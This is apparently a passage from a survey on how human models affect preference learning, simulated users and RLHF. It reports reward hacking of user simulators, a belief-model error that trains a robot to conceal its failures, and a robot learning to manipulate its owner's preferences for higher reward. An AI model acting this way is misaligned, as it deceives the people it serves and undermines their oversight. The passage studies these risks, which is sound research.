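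Practising with partners who follow different conventions is not always enough, because people also differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with many skilled partners who all made onion soup. When a person who disliked onions began a tomato soup, the agent added onions and made a worthless mixture. The paper concludes that agents should also practise with partners who have unusual preferences, even if those preferences lower the score. *CooT* (2025) instead trains agents to adjust to a new partner during play.

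### A building assistant and eight models of its user

The Overcooked agents knew the goal and only had to coordinate. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that also had to infer the goal. In their version of Minecraft, a person sees the blueprint of a house but the assistant does not. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

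Ordinary reinforcement learning hardly worked because most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these estimates to compare possible moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

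Simulating the person required a human model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. The table shows four of them. Prediction error is the average of −log P(the action a real person took), so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, close to Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, which plans for the highest reward | 6.85 | 100% |
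| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The nearly Boltzmann-rational model did worse than a uniform guess among the game's 20,000 or so actions, which would have an error of about 9.9. It found one efficient way to build and gave almost no probability to the many other ways that people use. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind real people. Adding planning brought its pace close to theirs.

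The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with imitation and planning did best. The better models used recordings from only five people and 18 games, so even a small amount of human data helped a lot.

Sixteen people then built a house in four conditions: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. With the new assistant, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

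The study is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for real people, at least in a game with known rules. It is weaker evidence about the human model, because the two artificial assistants differed in their whole training method and people tried only one of the eight assistants from the earlier comparison. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest building the human model by prompting a language model to act as a user, perhaps with further training on real conversations. Many developers already train and test agents with such simulated users.

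### Simulated customers are easier to serve

Few studies had directly compared simulated users with real ones when *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) did so. The largest comparison so far is in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout.

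The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose simulators made its work easier. They gave all the relevant details at once, while a person might start by asking for help with a return and give the order number only when asked. The GPT-4o simulator was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Short messages made up 1.0% of its total and 29.0% of people's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulators often politely tried another approach.

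Zhou and colleagues combine such differences into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they divide twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two rates. GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or 48%. The index averages the scores for four groups of behaviours with two other scores, which measure how closely the agent's success rates and the users' ratings match the results with real people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulators, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

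Simulated users also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 overrated the quality of the conversations by 18% of the scale, and how human the agent seemed by 55%. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check to be successful, so the success rates above measure how often the agent passed the check rather than how often it satisfied the customer. The participants were paid to play customers, and someone whose own flight is at stake may be even less patient.

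The gap between an agent's success with simulated customers and with people may be larger for newer models. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when three leading models played the customers, but 63.6% with people. However, the human figure matches the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the 20-point gap comes from the better agent.

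A simulator that makes the agent fail more often is not necessarily more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that agents do much worse with UserLM-8b, a simulator trained on 384,000 real conversations, than with GPT-4o as the user. It presents this as evidence of agent weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Zhou and colleagues also found that agents succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, but they blame the simulator's poor grasp of instructions. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent, and it scored only 62.0 on their index.

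### What agents learn from simulated users

An agent that trains with a simulated user can learn the simulator's habits instead of how to help people. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this user-simulator hacking. Its agent's rewards were higher and rose sooner when the simulator's wording varied little, which the paper attributes to over-specialisation. More varied wording reduced the problem.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how the simulated user an assistant trains with affects the people who later talk to it. They trained copies of a small chatbot with different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the AI judges that supplied the reward. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real people's messages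 to chatbots. In the final test, 283 people talked to the resulting assistants and chose between them.

The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards with that model, but people preferred it to the untrained chatbot only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the untrained chatbot 58.1% of the time, and to the assistant trained with role-play 57.3% of the time. Only the simulated user differed between the two trained assistants, so this is the clearest evidence that a wrong human model can waste an assistant's training.

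Further tests used real requests and AI judges. Giving the role-playing simulator a personality, such as impatience, improved the assistant, but it still did worse than the one trained with the realistic simulator. Using a larger role-playing model helped little, but enlarging the realistic simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate over the untrained chatbot from 68.4% to 75.0%. The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics or programming, where success depends less on finding out what the user wants. The assistants had only 3 billion parameters, and a stronger assistant might need less practice with realistic users.

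Phan and colleagues trained a simulator on human conversations, including some in which users had recorded why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. The simulator also learned 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements midway or not answering a question. Agents that practised with it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulators. This result is promising because Suh and colleagues found that tests with unfamiliar simulators gave similar results to their test with people. But the nine simulators may share faults, such as excessive patience, and an agent that depends on a patient user would then do well with all of them.

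## How can a wrong human model be corrected?

Developers who do not know how people turn preferences into choices, including the errors they make, could have the learner infer this from the same behaviour it uses to infer preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, and argue that favouring simple explanations does not help. Correcting a wrong human model therefore requires a further assumption about people or a change in how they give feedback.

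### Three explanations of the same evenings

Suppose a robot watches a person who, every evening for a year, rinses the plates, leaves the oven dirty and makes tea instead of coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann split any explanation of such behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the rule by which the person turns it into behaviour. An explanation fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, produces exactly the behaviour the robot saw.

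| How the person chooses | Reward for rinsing | Reward for cleaning the oven | Reward for tea over coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best option | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Always takes the worst option | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Follows a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three explanations predict every evening perfectly. But a robot that maximises the inferred rewards would rinse the plates if it accepted the explanation in the top row, but not if it accepted the one in the middle row.

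Watching the person in other kitchens would not resolve this ambiguity, although new environments can reduce the one that Skalse and Abate study. In any environment, someone who always takes the best option under one reward function behaves exactly like someone who always takes the worst option under its negative. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry, because reversing the signs of both β and the returns leaves every probability unchanged. Standard methods avoid the problem only by assuming that β is positive.

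Every possible reward function fits a person's behaviour if the person is modelled as acting from habit, regardless of reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function it cannot rule out.

A person who always takes the worst option sounds contrived, so a learner might try to exclude this explanation by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. An explanation that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. All three explanations are close to this minimum. If the program for the behaviour takes 10,000 bits, the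 habit explanation adds little more than an instruction to run it. The explanation in the top row also adds an instruction to reward whatever the program outputs and choose the highest reward. The explanation in the middle row adds two minus signs to that.

The top row is not a sensible explanation either, because it treats everything the person does as something they want. If they burn the toast every Sunday, it implies that they like burnt toast. Most of us would say that they want golden toast but get distracted. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an explanation that allows for such mistakes is longer, because a full account of human biases needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the account has to include the size of each effect.

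They present this last step as a conjecture, but they prove that an explanation with the opposite rewards and the opposite planner is about as simple as the sensible one. So even if the conjecture is false, a robot cannot use simplicity to decide whether to prevent the burning or help with it. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code.

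People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation. Evidence other than behaviour may also help. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker with a strong hand. She may want to win and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which, but only if they knew what each step represented.

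### Modelling known biases

Designers can give the learner a list of ways people err. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, and inferred the bias and the preferences together.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what a model of human bias can add. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days some of them take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. No constant discount factor fits both choices, because the first requires a daily factor above 0.909 and the second a factor below it. A Boltzmann learner that assumes a constant factor therefore has to treat one of the choices as random error. Hyperbolic discounting can fit both. Suppose, for example, that a sum due in D days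 is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.2D. The $110 is then worth more when both sums are about a month away (15.3 against 14.3), and the $100 is worth more when it is available immediately (100 against 91.7).

The list avoids the impossibility result because the designers left out the person who always chooses the worst option and the person with no preferences. The data don't rule out either one. The designers also decide which departures from rationality count as mistakes.

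An incomplete list of biases can still mislead the learner. Shah and colleagues describe a student who underestimates how long a paper will take. The student starts a month early, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. If hyperbolic discounting is the only bias on the list, the learner may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

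*Human irrationality* tested how much it helps to know a person's biases by simulating eight departures from perfect rationality, such as overrating the chance of good outcomes. When the learner knew the bias, seven of the eight revealed more about the person's rewards than perfect rationality did, for at least some strengths of the bias and with enough data. A learner that instead assumed Boltzmann rationality could end up worse off than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

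A driving simulation shows how a bias can help a learner infer a driver's reward function. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in the weight they gave to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and otherwise merged, so the learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of 50%.

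The learner did not need an exact model. In many cases, it beat the Boltzmann default when it knew the type of bias but not its strength, or when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. This is encouraging, but every person in these tests was simulated and acted alone. In the nearest example with several real people, Tian and colleagues inferred how many steps of reasoning each driver used about the others.

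A fixed list also leaves out people whose errors shrink with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a learner that watches someone who is still learning the task. They assume either that the person's average regret goes to zero or that their behaviour approaches Boltzmann rationality over time. They prove guarantees for several algorithms under these assumptions and show that other guarantees are impossible.

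### Learning the bias from other tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of listing biases. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Training can adjust either the network or the rewards, keeping the other fixed, until the policy matches the person's behaviour.

To make progress against the impossibility result, they assume that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That is not enough, since someone might always choose worst in every task, so they add one of two further assumptions:

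- The learner already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, then training adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The researchers tested both versions on 12 simulated people, six with random noise in their actions and six without. Each group contained one person with no other bias and five with biases such as overconfidence or hyperbolic discounting. The table shows the reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

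| What the learner does | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal person | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learns both, with no such start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses an exact planner and assumes near-optimality | 96 | 48 | 72 |

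The fifth row illustrates the impossibility result. For the person who really was optimal, the network without the optimal start predicted 72% of their actions on new maps, compared with 64% for the network with it, but it was almost useless for finding out what they wanted. Developers therefore cannot check a learned human model only by how well it predicts behaviour.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning biases is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. The table supports this only for people whose actions have no random noise. When actions were noisy, the exact planner did much worse than the learned ones in most cases, though an exact planner that accounted for noise might have done better.

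The assumptions are hard to meet. The version with known rewards required knowing what the person wanted in 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues also expect real people's biases to differ between tasks, because people use different rules of thumb for each task. The experiments did not include real people or data that mixed people with different biases.

### Giving less weight to answers that look biased

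For RLHF, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge of each comparison. The judge estimates the probability D that the evaluator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(θ − D))]

where θ is the probability at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice that is 10% likely to reflect a bias gets a β of 0.98, and one that is 90% likely gets 0.02.

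The Linda problem is a well-known example of such a bias. People read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three of four evaluators make this mistake. When the two answers have equal scores, each comparison changes the reward model in proportion to its β. The three mistaken choices have a combined weight of 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 and the correct one has a weight of 0.98, so the correct answer ends up with the higher score. With a fixed β, the mistaken answer would have three times the weight of the correct one and would end up with the higher score.

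This correction can't fix a mistake that all four evaluators make, because a low β slows the training but doesn't reverse its direction. The method therefore needs some evaluators who avoid the mistake, or similar questions that people get right. It also treats a bias as unreliability, whereas a model of the bias itself could use the biased choice as evidence.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, using simulated evaluators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after training with a fixed β of 1, and 67.6% after training with the variable β. Even when the evaluators made five biased choices for every correct one, the model trained with the variable β was correct 53.5% of the time. The model's score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

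The improvement depended on how often the judge was right. For 21 of the biases, the judge picked the more biased answer more than 85% of the time, and accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed β. For the four biases on which it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was consistently wrong, then reversed its verdicts on them. They also used correct answers to help choose k and θ.

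The method assumes that the judge and the labelled examples correctly identify mistakes. That is reasonable for probability puzzles, but there is no answer key for whether plates need rinsing. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend the method only where psychologists have found that people reason poorly. Their simulated evaluators all had the same underlying preferences. If people's underlying preferences differ, a judge that mistakes an unusual preference for a bias would reduce the influence of whoever holds it.

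### A belief model that covers the true one

Lang and colleagues showed that a learner may be unable to determine an evaluator's values even if it knows what the evaluator believes happened. They modelled a belief as a probability for every possible course of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead model beliefs about features, which are general properties that people care about. An evening's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person likes it. The person judges a report in the same way, using the features they believe were present.

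This can resolve the earlier example of the dripping tap, in which the owner scores a silent report at −3 and thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failed repair. Suppose that only two features matter in these reports, a ruined spare part (p) and a concealed failure (c), and that an evening with neither is worth 0. A reported failure involves only the ruined part. The owner's scores of −5 and −3 then give

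p = −5

0.5p + 0.5c = −3

so c = −1. A hidden failure is therefore worth −6 and leaving the tap alone is worth 0, which are the true values. The learner can now find that reporting failures is better than hiding them.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback determines the value of every possible evening. This holds if the features of each possible evening are a weighted sum of the features that the person expects after various observations. Here a hidden failure has exactly twice the features that the owner expects after a silent report, so it has twice the value. If the data contained no reported failures, the learner could not determine the value of one, because the owner always expects the two features in equal amounts after a silent report.

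Nobody has a list of the features a real person uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model can replace the true one. A model covers the true one if, for any values the person might have, it can represent both the value of every evening and the feedback that would result. They prove that if such a model is also complete, it leads to the right values. For example, a designer might split the ruined part into its price and the waste it creates. The learner could not determine how much the owner minds each, but this would not matter as long as the two always occur together.

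Designers need a human model broad enough to include the true one but restrictive enough for the available feedback to determine how much the owner values each possible evening. The broadest model here gives every evening its own value. It covers the owner but is not complete, so the original ambiguity returns. One of Lang and Forré's examples restricts the model with a symmetry, as when an owner doesn't care which of two identical racks holds the plates.

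Covering does not protect against wrong assumptions about the owner's beliefs. If the owner thinks there is a 25% chance that a silent report hides a failure, they score such a report 0.25 × (−5) + 0.25 × (−1) = −1.5. A learner that assumes 50% solves 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5c = −1.5 and gets c = 2, so it infers that the owner likes concealment and trains the robot to hide its failures.

Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain most features that people care about. This would only require the person's features to be weighted sums of the model's, in a way that also matches the person's beliefs. Their paper is theoretical, and they have not tested this. They consider only one person and assume that the feedback accurately reflects what that person believes happened. An evaluator who always gave the worse report the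 higher score would still lead the learner to the opposite values.

### Changing how people answer

Developers can ask people to behave as the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tries this in a game in which a van drives across a grid. Each move on an ordinary road subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. People compare short clips of the van, usually three moves long.

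The usual human model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher score so far. An alternative model assumes that they prefer the clip with less regret, which is the drop in the best final score the van could still reach. Suppose the van starts seven moves from its destination. In clip A it collects a coin while driving three moves farther away, so its score is −2 and its best possible final score is 39. In clip B it drives three moves closer, so its score is −3 and its best possible final score is 44. The score model predicts that people choose clip A 73% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they choose clip B 99% of the time.

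The researchers tried to influence people towards each model in three studies:

- They showed people the score or the regret of every clip, in groups of 39 to 43 people.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two and to choose by it, in groups of 10.
- They changed only the question, in groups of 9. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the score model, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the regret model.

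The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended model, and the effect in percentage points.

| Method | Intended model | Control group | Influenced group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Score | 48.6% | 75.3% | 26.7 |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | 19.9 |
| Teaching the rule | Score | 53.7% | 75.5% | 21.8 |
| Teaching the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | 6.6 |
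| Changing the question | Score | 54.8% | 65.2% | 10.4 |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | −1.2 |

All the effects except the last were statistically significant, but the tests treated each comparison as independent. In the second and third studies, hundreds of comparisons came from only 9 or 10 people per group, so one or two unusual people could have influenced the results. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the teaching study and 33 of 60 from the question study for poor understanding or attention, so the effects may differ with less careful evaluators.

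Showing the numbers is impractical outside an experiment because it requires the true reward function. Teaching is more realistic, and a follow-up study tested whether it carries over to a new game with different rewards. Matches with the score model rose from 60.0% to 86.3%, while matches with the regret model stayed at about 73%. People in the regret group found it harder to concentrate and rated their ability to work out the answer lower. In another follow-up, which added random outcomes to the game, neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction.

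Better agreement with the model usually led to better reward functions, but not when people learned the score rule in the original game. Most pairs in that study compared clips of equal length. Adding the same amount to the score for every move changes both clips' totals equally, so such pairs cannot show whether a move loses or gains a point. A van that gained a point per move would never deliver anything. The results improved when the researchers added 50 computer-labelled pairs in which one van reached its destination early, so suitable comparisons are needed even when the human model is correct.

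Unlike the others, this approach responds to the impossibility result by assuming that people can and will follow a rule. Developers can check this assumption on practice questions with known answers. The studies had many participants, but all of them had learned the same reward function and judged a single van. The studies therefore do not show what happens when evaluators disagree, or when they judge a team of agents. A common rule might at least remove the disagreements that arise only because people interpret the question differently.

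### Training or undue influence?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their survey suggests that people notice the difference between the two. It asked people how often they agreed that the rule they had learned picked the better path, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the regret rule and only 4.2 for the score rule, yet people followed the score rule in about three quarters of their choices.

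Asking someone which clip has the higher score is different from asking which clip they like, but the answer is still useful if the learner interprets it as a report about the score. The person's own values still determine the score. Teaching them that coins are worth more than they thought would be undue influence, as would treating answers given under instruction as proof that they approve of the result.

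Armstrong and Mindermann offer a more formal test, under which an AI system overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret by that function. A manipulative advertisement does this when it gets people to buy something they don't want, and a naive learner then counts the purchase as evidence that they wanted it. But the test requires knowing the true reward function, which behaviour alone cannot reveal. It also has no neutral starting point, so a system that fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them.

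They also show why a system might learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for serving its owner's actual tastes. It could instead talk the owner into a routine that suits someone who is very easy to please. That routine is worth 100 if the owner is such a person and 9.5 if not. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that the owner is that easy to please, the routine has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. This is more than 10, so the robot will choose to persuade the owner.

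The same danger is smaller when developers write the instructions and the system being trained cannot change them. But developers still have a stake in the answers, and a rule that makes people's choices easier to predict may also make their objections harder to see. One safeguard would be to show the finished system's behaviour to people who never received the training and ask them, in neutral words, whether they like it.
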